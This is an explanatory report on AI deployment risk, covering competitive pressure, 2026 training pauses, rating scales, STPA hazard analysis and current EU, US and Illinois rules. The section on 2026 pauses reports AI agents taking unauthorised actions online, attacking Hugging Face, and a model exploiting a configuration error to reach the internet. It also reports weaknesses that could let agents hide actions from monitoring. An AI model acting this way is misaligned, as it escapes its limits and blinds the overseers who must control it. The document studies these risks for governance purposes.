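The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had a near miss. A different crew encountered the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's report left out details that would have helped maintenance staff understand the problem.

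The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that commercial pressure can weaken testing, review and training at the same time, even in a heavily regulated industry. It cannot show how a machine-learning model would fail, or how much the pressure raised the risk. Airbus developed the competing A320neo under the same rivalry, and that aircraft has had no comparable pair of crashes.

### Policy changes and pauses in 2026

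In the race model, a team takes more precautions when it has a larger lead. Anthropic similarly tied pausing to its lead in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

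Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some training that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions online.

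OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

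OpenAI also halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop others.

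These decisions show that companies sometimes pause or delay work despite competition. But OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause came after agents had already got out of control, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would have been careful enough without an incident. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because no incident prompted it and it came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons.

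The pace of development makes a testing delay harder to judge. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, but a test period of the same length also has to cover twice as much change.

### When the market rewards safety

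In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can drive a "race to the bottom", but argues that it can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar influence.

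In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this effect but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race. Amodei partly concedes this, since he says being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Liability, reputation and customer choice work best when harm is visible, people can trace it to the firm responsible, and it falls on those who buy the product. A driverless taxi crash that injures a passenger meets these conditions fairly well. A cancer missed by the skin cancer app does not, because users cannot see the error and may never connect a late diagnosis with the app. When a hiring model wrongly rejects applicants, the harm falls on them, but the customer is the employer.

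Suppose a firm can save $2 million by cutting a month of testing, but the cut adds $10 million in expected harm. The testing is worth the money to the firm only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of that harm. If victims can trace and recover only a tenth, the firm expects to pay $1 million, so it still gains $1 million by cutting the testing.

Even a severe penalty can prevent an accident only if managers see the danger in time. The 737 MAX crashes were highly visible, investigators traced them to the aircraft, and the airlines that had bought it lost money. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the fleet to cost it more than $18 billion. That loss gave Boeing a strong reason to be careful in future, but it came too late to prevent the crashes. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules but says they cannot ensure safety on their own. Arnold and Toner similarly thought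 that pressure from consumers might make AI safer but was unlikely to be enough.

### Signs an outsider can look for

A regulator or large customer can compare how long a firm tests each new version. A shorter period may mean only that the firm has automated its tests, so they should also ask which tests, if any, it dropped. The comparison should also account for how much the system has changed, since four weeks may be enough for a small update but not for a model with new permissions.

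Departures of safety staff are easy to notice but hard to interpret. If 12% of a firm's employees leave in a typical year, there is about an 11% chance that three or more members of a ten-person safety team will leave that year through ordinary turnover alone. For 15 or more members of a 50-person team, the chance is below 1%. A firm can also strengthen or empty a safety team through transfers, without anyone leaving the company. Anthropic, for instance, said it would use its six-week delay to move technical staff into safety and security work.

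Confidential surveys can reveal pressure while staff are still in their jobs. In 2016, two years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing surveyed employees who checked its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. A US House committee reported that 39% of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure".

Outsiders can also watch for changes to a firm's own rules. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) publicly archives safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as its programme of paying outsiders to do so. Anthropic removed this goal in October after reporting early completion, so a deleted goal is not necessarily a broken promise. There is more reason for suspicion when a firm relaxes a rule that was about to block a release.

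The exceptions a firm grants internally rarely become public, so a regulator would have to ask for a list of them, with the reason for each, who approved it and when it expires. Renewals are especially informative because they can show that a firm has in effect dropped a test, for example by letting one release skip it to meet a deadline and then letting the next three skip it because nothing went wrong.

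## Rating a deployment before it goes live

A firm's list of exceptions shows which safeguards it has skipped, but a regulator also has to judge which safeguards the deployment needs. Rating scales and hazard analysis can help with this before a system goes live. Rating scales score the deployment on several risk factors. Hazard analysis works back from the harm people want to prevent to the decisions that could cause it.

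One of Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios shows how the two differ. A large electricity company, Enercorp, runs its power plants with software called OptiVolt, which uses a model trained on years of market data to predict profits minute by minute. OptiVolt starts plants when the model predicts high profits and shuts them down when it predicts losses. One day an engineer fixing a bug at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public feed that OptiVolt monitors. The mistake lasts only a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has ordered several large plants to shut down, and the whole region loses power.

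### A rating scale

Williams and Yampolskiy's 2021 scheme begins with a list of "targets", the things an AI system can affect. In a chemical plant, these might include a valve, the flow through it and the reaction further along the pipe. For OptiVolt, they include the regional grid and the turbines inside Enercorp's plants.

The rater then assesses whether people could intervene in time. This takes four ratings:

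- **Time delay** is how long the AI's output takes to affect the target, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours).
- **Observability** runs from 0 for a black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone can understand.
- **Human attention** is the number of hours a day that someone monitors the system when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks.
- **Correctability** runs from 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial).

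To estimate the maximum damage, the rater imagines that a saboteur has taken control of the target. Accidents will almost always do less harm than this. The rater also judges the target's coupling and complexity, and reads the risk of a normal accident from a table:

| | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium coupling** | Low | Medium | High |
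| **Loose coupling** | Low | Low | Medium |

A similar table combines the energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", which is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well. The table shows how much damage an accident would probably do and whom it would harm, whether operators, other staff and users, bystanders, or future generations. Four other scales cover the AI itself, including its autonomy and its potential to escape confinement.

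The scenario leaves out many details, but OptiVolt might get these ratings:

| | Regional grid | Turbines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time delay | Seconds | Weeks |
| Observability | 1 | 3 |
| Human attention | A few hours a day | One check a month |
| Correctability | 1 | 3 |
| Coupling and complexity | Tight, complex | Loose, linear |
| Risk of a normal accident | Catastrophic | Low |
| Maximum damage | Region-wide blackout | Dozens of wrecked turbines |

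Williams and Yampolskiy use rules that match particular ratings to safeguards, rather than adding the ratings up. The grid's ratings trigger most of these rules. If the delay is short and observability or attention is poor, the system needs extra monitoring. If correctability is low and the system has to keep running, it needs a backup that does not use AI. If the risk of a normal accident is medium or higher, the operator should simplify the parts around the AI and control them centrally. If the potential damage is great, the system needs human oversight and conventional safeguards, as well as an ethics committee if that damage could affect bystanders.

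A company that followed these rules might well have prevented the blackout, for example by setting a fixed limit on how much generating capacity OptiVolt could shut down in an hour. But it might instead have hired people to watch OptiVolt, who could not have reacted within seconds. The ratings also do not identify the public feed as a danger. A careful rater would notice the feed when judging how tightly OptiVolt is coupled to other systems, but a rating of "tight" does not record what could go wrong with the feed.

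In Arnold and Toner's sequel, Enercorp installs a new version of the software that discards obviously false data. During a long heat wave, the software keeps changing the plants' output to profit from price movements. Its algorithm ignores wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and cause more blackouts. A rater who gave the turbines a low risk of a normal accident would have had little reason to worry about them, and another rater might not have listed them. Imagining a saboteur would have helped, since running turbines past their limits is an obvious way to damage a power company.

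Raters can easily underestimate the maximum damage. Williams and Yampolskiy put it at a few hundred dollars for a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, whom paramedics had to free. The estimate also depends on which backups the rater assumes will work. For example, the worst result of a fault in a nuclear plant's cooling system could be a lost day of production, a ruined core, or harm to millions of people.

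### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed from the idea that accidents can happen without any part failing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Every device worked as designed, but the ferries' motion disabled the cars, which were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived.

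An STPA analysis has four steps.

**1. Losses and hazards.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, and then the states of the whole system that could lead to them. For Enercorp, the losses would include injuries, interrupted power and wrecked equipment. The hazards would include its plants generating too little power to meet demand or running beyond their physical limits. False data in the feed is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early can lead analysts to overlook others. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as the requirement that the plants generate enough power to meet demand.

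**2. Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of which people and systems command which others, and what information comes back. At Enercorp, control-room staff supervise OptiVolt, and OptiVolt commands the plants. The analysts then list each controller's responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and where that information comes from. This step alone could expose both weaknesses. To meet demand, OptiVolt needs data on how much power is on the grid, and if its only source is the public feed, it cannot detect when the feed is wrong. To keep the plants within their limits, a person or system needs data on turbine wear, which OptiVolt does not use.

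**3. Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard. Dobbe lists four types of error:

| Type of error | Example at Enercorp |
| --- | --- |
| An unsafe command | OptiVolt shuts down a plant that the region needs |
| A missing command | OptiVolt does not slow a plant whose turbines are close to failing |
| A command at the wrong time | OptiVolt shuts down one plant before its replacement is running |
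| A command that lasts too long or stops too soon | OptiVolt keeps making rapid changes in output for five weeks |

**4. Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe command might not take effect. In the first blackout, OptiVolt receives false data about the grid and sends a command that would have been reasonable if the data had been correct. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in the same way. When the spacecraft extended its legs, its sensors falsely signalled contact with the ground, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. A scenario like this leads to a specific requirement. For example, OptiVolt must not shut down a second large plant until an independent measurement confirms the surplus.

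STPA is therefore better than the rating scale at showing what to fix. But it gives no probabilities, so Enercorp might end up with a hundred scenarios that it could rank only by the size of the loss. Analysts using STPA can record that OptiVolt's forecasts may be wrong, but they need tests to find out how often. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the causes of the two blackouts are easy to find after reading the story. Leveson and Thomas write that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

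Mylius (2025) applied STPA to advanced AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study a typical AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. They worked from public documents, as an outside regulator might have to. The documents described technical controls such as access limits and monitoring in some detail, but did not name who could pause or restrict the agent or who had to report incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could scale one back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that real companies may have people in these roles, and they write a disclosure request for each gap.

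### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is, which STPA does not. Analysts break an accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Suppose simulated data get into the public feed once every five years, the new version of OptiVolt fails to reject false data one time in ten, and half of the resulting shutdowns cause a blackout. The expected rate is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 blackouts a year, or one a century.

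The least certain figure in this estimate is the one-in-ten chance that OptiVolt accepts false data. Enercorp may have measured it with obviously false data, such as negative prices, but the grid operator's simulated data are designed to look real. If OptiVolt accepts the simulated data every time, the estimated rate rises to one blackout a decade.

Precise risk estimates can be far off. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer that calculated that a cell in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, would take about 55 years to fly that many hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

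Leveson and Thomas also object that these calculations treat failures as random, which they say is wrong for software and people. That is too sweeping a reason to reject probabilities for AI. A program may always make the same mistake on the same input, but inputs vary, and testers with enough representative data can estimate how often the inputs that cause mistakes occur. Carlucci and colleagues considered a probabilistic approach for their coding agent and rejected it for lack of such data. There is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. Enercorp is better able to estimate probabilities because it can count errors in the feed and replay old data through OptiVolt.

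### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst score

A regulator with hundreds of deployments to inspect may want a single score for each, to decide where to start. How it combines the ratings into that score can change the order of inspection. In this invented example, an insurer's AI agent settles small claims for broken phones without review, and a model schedules repairs to a town's water pumps. A score of 1 means low risk and 5 means high risk.

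| | Claims agent | Pump model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 5 | 2 |
| Coupling | 1 | 3 |
| Lack of human review | 5 | 3 |
| Possible damage | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **12** | **11** |
| **Product** | **25** | **54** |
| **Worst score** | **5** | **3** |

The claims agent ranks first if the regulator adds the scores or takes the worst one, but multiplying them puts the pump model first, with a score more than twice as high.

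Adding the scores suits factors that cause harm separately. Multiplying them suits factors that have to occur together, as in Srivastava and Sah's formula, where a failure does no damage unless it gets past the safeguards. Taking the worst score suits cases when one factor alone can make a deployment unacceptable. Multiplying seems most accurate here, because speed and lack of review matter much less when the possible damage is small. But it also makes the result depend heavily on the rating for possible damage. If a second rater gave the claims agent 3 for possible damage, its product would rise to 75 and it would rank first again.

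Multiplying likelihood and damage scores assumes that a 4 represents twice as much as a 2, which need not be true. Suppose each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase. A deployment that scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for damage then has the same expected loss as one that scores 3 for both. Adding the scores correctly rates the two equally, at 6 each, but multiplying gives 5 and 9. Raters therefore need to define what each step means before they choose how to combine the scores.

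A deployment's rating can depend heavily on how its scores are combined. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier, because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. For instance, a decision support tool with an average score of 1.42 counts as high-risk because it handles regulated data. The scheme also uses the average to separate low risk from medium, but this has no effect. An agent is in the low tier only if every score is 1, which already makes the average 1.

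A worst-score rule tends to put most deployments in the upper tiers. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues rate, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject is medium-risk. The rule also magnifies small rating errors. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each. The rater will put the agent in the high tier 46% of the time, and two such raters will disagree about the tier half the time.

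Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a weighted sum to rate AI agents in financial firms:

**Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools**

Impact scores range from 1 to 10 and autonomy scores from 1 to 5. Each tool adds points, from 0.5 if it only reads internal data to 5 if it can take irreversible actions such as bank transfers. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score at 20 because simple addition can exaggerate the danger of harmless tools. In one of their examples, a hypothetical agent searches company documents with 60 read-only tools. Simple addition would give it 32 points and wrongly rank it near the top tier, but their formula gives it 9.2, which is in the lowest of three tiers.

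The cap creates a different problem, because 60 read-only tools and four bank-transfer tools both get the maximum score of 20. An agent with the transfer tools could still rank higher for its impact and autonomy, but the tool score no longer shows which agent can lose the company's money.

### Whether the ratings work

Before relying on a rating, a regulator needs to know whether independent raters would agree on it and whether deployments with worse ratings have more accidents. Neither Williams and Yampolskiy nor Liu and colleagues report testing either. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried their formula on 17 simulated agents, with settings they chose. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents. They regard this as normal for such methods, which allow others to check the analysts' judgements but do not eliminate judgement.

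The published examples suggest that agreement between raters could be poor. Williams and Yampolskiy give Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech, only 2 out of 5 for correctability. But they also write that switching it off had no practical downside, which should earn a high score by their own definition. Liu and colleagues say payment agents can execute purchases and payments, but give them 1 for "action authority", the score for systems that can only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move the payment agents from medium risk to high.

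Testing whether inspectors agree would be fairly easy. Two inspectors could each sort the same 100 deployments into tiers without consulting each other. Suppose they agree on 70, and each puts 60% in the high tier, 30% in the medium and 10% in the low. They would agree on about 46 by chance alone (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46), so the raw 70% overstates how consistently they apply the tiers. Their agreement beyond chance is (70 − 46) ÷ (100 − 46), or 44% of the maximum possible.

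Testing whether the ratings predict failures takes longer. If 10% of deployments rated high-risk and 5% of those rated low-risk had a reportable failure each year, a study would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Serious accidents are much rarer than that, so the study would have to count near misses and minor failures as well. It would also have to account for safeguards that firms add after a high-risk rating, because if every such firm fixed its system, the rating might appear not to predict failures.

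### What a regulator can ask for

Inspectors can check many facts about a deployment without agreeing on a score. They could ask the operator for these documents:

| Document | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| A list of everything the system can read, change or command | Permissions the task does not need |
| A diagram of who can command, override or pause the system | Decisions that nobody has clear authority to make |
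| A list of data sources, with what happens if each is false or missing | Dependence on a single unchecked source |
| Test results for each operating condition | Conditions that nobody has tested |
| Reviewers' workloads and the share of planted errors they catch | Human review that exists only on paper |
| A log of near misses and of safeguards that misfired | Problems that have not yet caused an accident |
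| Written rules for when staff must stop the system | Staff who would wait for a diagnosis first |

Documents describe how a system is supposed to work, so inspectors should also ask for demonstrations. Enercorp could feed simulated data showing a surplus into a copy of OptiVolt that isn't connected to the plants, and see which shutdown commands the copy issues. A company with an AI agent could try a forbidden action using the agent's login, or restore a deleted database from its backup while the inspector times it.

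A shutdown drill measures how quickly staff can stop the system:

1. The inspector and one manager agree on a harmless fault, such as a copy of the system that sends wrong commands to a simulator but triggers the normal alarms. They do not tell the staff on duty when it will happen.
2. The inspector records when the fault begins, when someone notices it, when someone decides to stop the system, and when the last wrong command goes out.
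3. Staff switch to the fallback, and the inspector records how long it takes to carry the full workload.
4. They repeat the drill on other shifts, including at night and at the busiest time of day.

Suppose Enercorp's staff take two minutes to notice the fault, three to decide what to do and one to stop OptiVolt. If OptiVolt can shut down a plant every 30 seconds, it could shut down 12 plants in those six minutes. If losing three would cause a blackout, staff can't realistically respond fast enough, so Enercorp needs an automatic limit.

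A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability, since even ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The slowest drill is often more informative than the average, because it may reveal a problem such as a night shift without the authority to stop the system. A drill on a copy cannot show how the real plants would behave during the switch to the fallback, so Enercorp would have to test that separately, one plant at a time and when it has power to spare.

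### Cost, gaming and false precision

Using a rating scale might take an afternoon, whereas STPA needs people who know the system well and have time to work through every command. Suppose an analysis costs $60,000 and would cut the annual chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. It would save an expected $100,000 a year and pay for itself in just over seven months. For a system that could do at most $100,000 of damage, the same cut would save only $1,000 a year. A regulator could therefore require a quick rating for every deployment and STPA only where the possible damage is large. But a firm that underestimates the damage, as Williams and Yampolskiy did with the vacuum cleaner, would escape the closer analysis.

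Better guidance and software may reduce the effort STPA takes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new analysts can get stuck there. The procedure also gives reviewers a way to look for missing scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a language model tool that helps with hazard analysis, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include releasing a report before anyone has resolved its errors and letting an altered system description steer the analysis. An operator that uses such a tool still needs someone who could notice a missing hazard.

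Firms have a reason to aim for a low rating if a high one brings more work. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, an agent with an impact of 9, an autonomy of 4 and four tools for irreversible payments scores 29.6, just above the 28.5 needed for the top tier. If its owner merged the four tools into one, the score would fall to 23.6 and the agent would drop to the second tier, even though it could still make the same payments. A firm can also draw the system's boundary narrowly. Enercorp, for example, could leave the public feed out of its analysis on the grounds that another organisation runs it. Inspectors can discourage both tactics by asking for the evidence behind each score and rating a random sample of deployments themselves.

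A risk score can look more precise than the judgements behind it. Another of Narayanan and Nagaraj's agents, which reports on a firm's capital, scores 29.0 and is in the top tier. If a rater gave it 9 for impact instead of 10, it would score 26.6 and fall to the second tier. Regulators could ask for a range instead of a single number, and place a deployment in the higher tier if its range crosses a threshold.

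Even an accurate rating goes out of date. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the rating whenever the system's abilities, tools or setting change. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its supplier changes the underlying model, until the agent passes its tests again. If the supplier released a new version every month and the tests took a week, the agent would be out of use almost a quarter of the time. A firm could avoid most of this downtime by keeping the old version running while it tests the new one, if the supplier still offers the old version.

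## Risk factors in current law

Rules in the European Union and the United States already include several risk factors, but officials seldom use them to rate individual deployments. Most of the rules first sort systems by their use or by the computing power used to train the model. Officials then consider features such as autonomy and reversibility when deciding which systems to list, or which safeguards the listed systems need.

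### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs outside safety certification, such as many medical devices. Others have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the annex lists particular uses, so not every AI system in these areas is high-risk.

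The European Commission can add uses to Annex III of the EU AI Act, and Article 7(2) lists what it must consider. The criteria include how far a system acts by itself, whether a person can override a harmful decision, how widely people use the system, how many people it could harm, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected depend on the system's outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out. For example, a patient waiting for an ambulance cannot choose a different dispatch program.

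These criteria guide the Commission when it changes the list. An inspector cannot use them to declare a single deployment high-risk on the grounds that nobody can override it. The Commission can add uses only in areas that Annex III already covers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it safely. The article does not set a maximum caseload, so a firm could give a reviewer all these abilities and still allow only 20 seconds per case.

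For electricity supply, Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component. It is unclear whether this includes OptiVolt, the fictional software that shut down power plants when it predicted losses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes systems that people use only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. OptiVolt's owner could argue that the software only maximises profit, and a regulator could reply that a region-wide blackout endangers people. The owner might add that OptiVolt did not malfunction in the first blackout, since it responded correctly to false data.

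### When the EU duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But it moved machinery to a group of products governed mainly by their own safety laws.

Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose a private power company starts using a high-risk system in November 2027. Two years later, it halves its control-room staff and connects the system to twice as many plants. The deployment has become more dangerous, but the company could argue that the exemption still applies because the system's design has not changed.

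### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside chatbots and AI agents. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Union presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's autonomy, scalability, number of registered users and the tools it can use. *Recital 111*, which explains the purpose of this power, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

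Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. This threshold is easy to check but measures reach only roughly. A model with 9,000 business users that each employ 1,000 people could affect 9 million workers and still fall below it, while a model with 10,000 self-employed users would meet it.

The most detailed list of risk factors is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for developers of these models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose whether to sign it, and those who do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code asks developers to consider these possible sources of systemic risk, among others:

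- access to tools, to other AI systems, and to physical systems such as critical infrastructure
- how much human oversight the model has
- how easily it can run at high speed or in parallel, and how many people and businesses use it
- unreliable performance, and a lack of explainability
- interactions and conflicts with other AI systems

Developers also have to consider whether harm could outpace attempts to limit it, set off chain reactions, or be hard to reverse. They choose when to run extra tests, which can include when there is a change in who uses the model or what it can access. Giving a model new permissions could therefore trigger more testing.

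The code places duties on the developer of a model, but not on customers who build systems with it. The developer should consider what software others may foreseeably put the model into, but it may never learn that a customer has given an agent the password to the customer's only backups. The code also defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, so it does not cover an accident that thousands of copies of an ordinary model could cause.

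### Federal rules in the United States

A White House memorandum of April 2025 defines "high-impact" AI for US government agencies. The memorandum applies mainly to government, not private firms, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the definition, under which AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, including civil rights, access to jobs or housing, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

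Whether a use meets this definition can depend on how a human reviews the AI's output. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office, the output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work. Under the guidance, however, human oversight alone does not exempt a use.

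The same program could therefore be high-impact in one benefits office and not in another. It probably is high-impact if clerks approve a risk score within 20 seconds, but it may not be if they spend an hour checking the evidence in each case. Classifying a program by how staff use it is more accurate than classifying the software alone, but it gives an agency a reason to overstate how carefully its staff check. Planting errors in some cases would test whether staff are as careful as the agency claims.

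The Department of Homeland Security published voluntary guidelines for private operators of critical infrastructure in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for them. Operators can still follow the guidelines, but they give regulators no power to require safeguards.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone further than the federal government in regulating AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The May 2026 text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

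From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have comparable laws but do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the May text, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties, which include following a published framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover models the developer uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor could find that the developer fully complied with a lax one. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that must hire an auditor.

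The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

1. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight".
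3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Many serious accidents would fall outside this definition. For example, a frontier model could misread a data feed and cut a region's power, killing 100 people, without doing any of these things. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as damage.

### How the rules compare

The table compares the criteria described above. A dash means the criteria omit that factor, though another part of the same law may address it.

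| Risk factor | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | US federal definition | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | – | Harm that outpaces attempts to limit it | – | – |
| Complexity and coupling | – | Chain reactions, lack of explainability | – | – |
| Limited human review | Autonomy, override, duty to allow oversight | Level of human oversight | Whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision | "No meaningful human oversight" |
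| Learned components | Quality of training data | Unreliable performance | – | Covers only models trained on broad data |
| Permissions | Tools a model can use | Access to tools and physical systems | – | – |
| Irreversible outcomes | How easily people can reverse the outcome | Harm that is hard to reverse | – | – |
| Many copies or users | Extent of use, number of users | Scalability, number of users | – | – |
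| Interacting agents | – | Interactions and conflicts with other AI | – | – |
| Competitive pressure | – | Indirectly, through a healthy risk culture | – | Indirectly, through protection for whistleblowers |

Human review is the only factor in all four columns, but its effect differs. In the EU, high-risk systems must allow for it. In US agencies, careful human review can remove a use of AI from the high-impact class. In Illinois, the lack of human review is part of the definition of one type of catastrophe.

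The code comes closest to a full list of risk factors, but it is voluntary and applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The other three sets of criteria include neither speed nor tight coupling, so none of the four covers these factors for a firm that deploys a system built on a smaller model.

No rule in the table addresses competitive pressure directly, but Illinois comes closest to a practical check on it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the state requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, send them monthly updates, and give directors a quarterly summary. An engineer whose manager cut a test to meet a deadline would then have a way to tell the board.

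### Sorting by use or computing power

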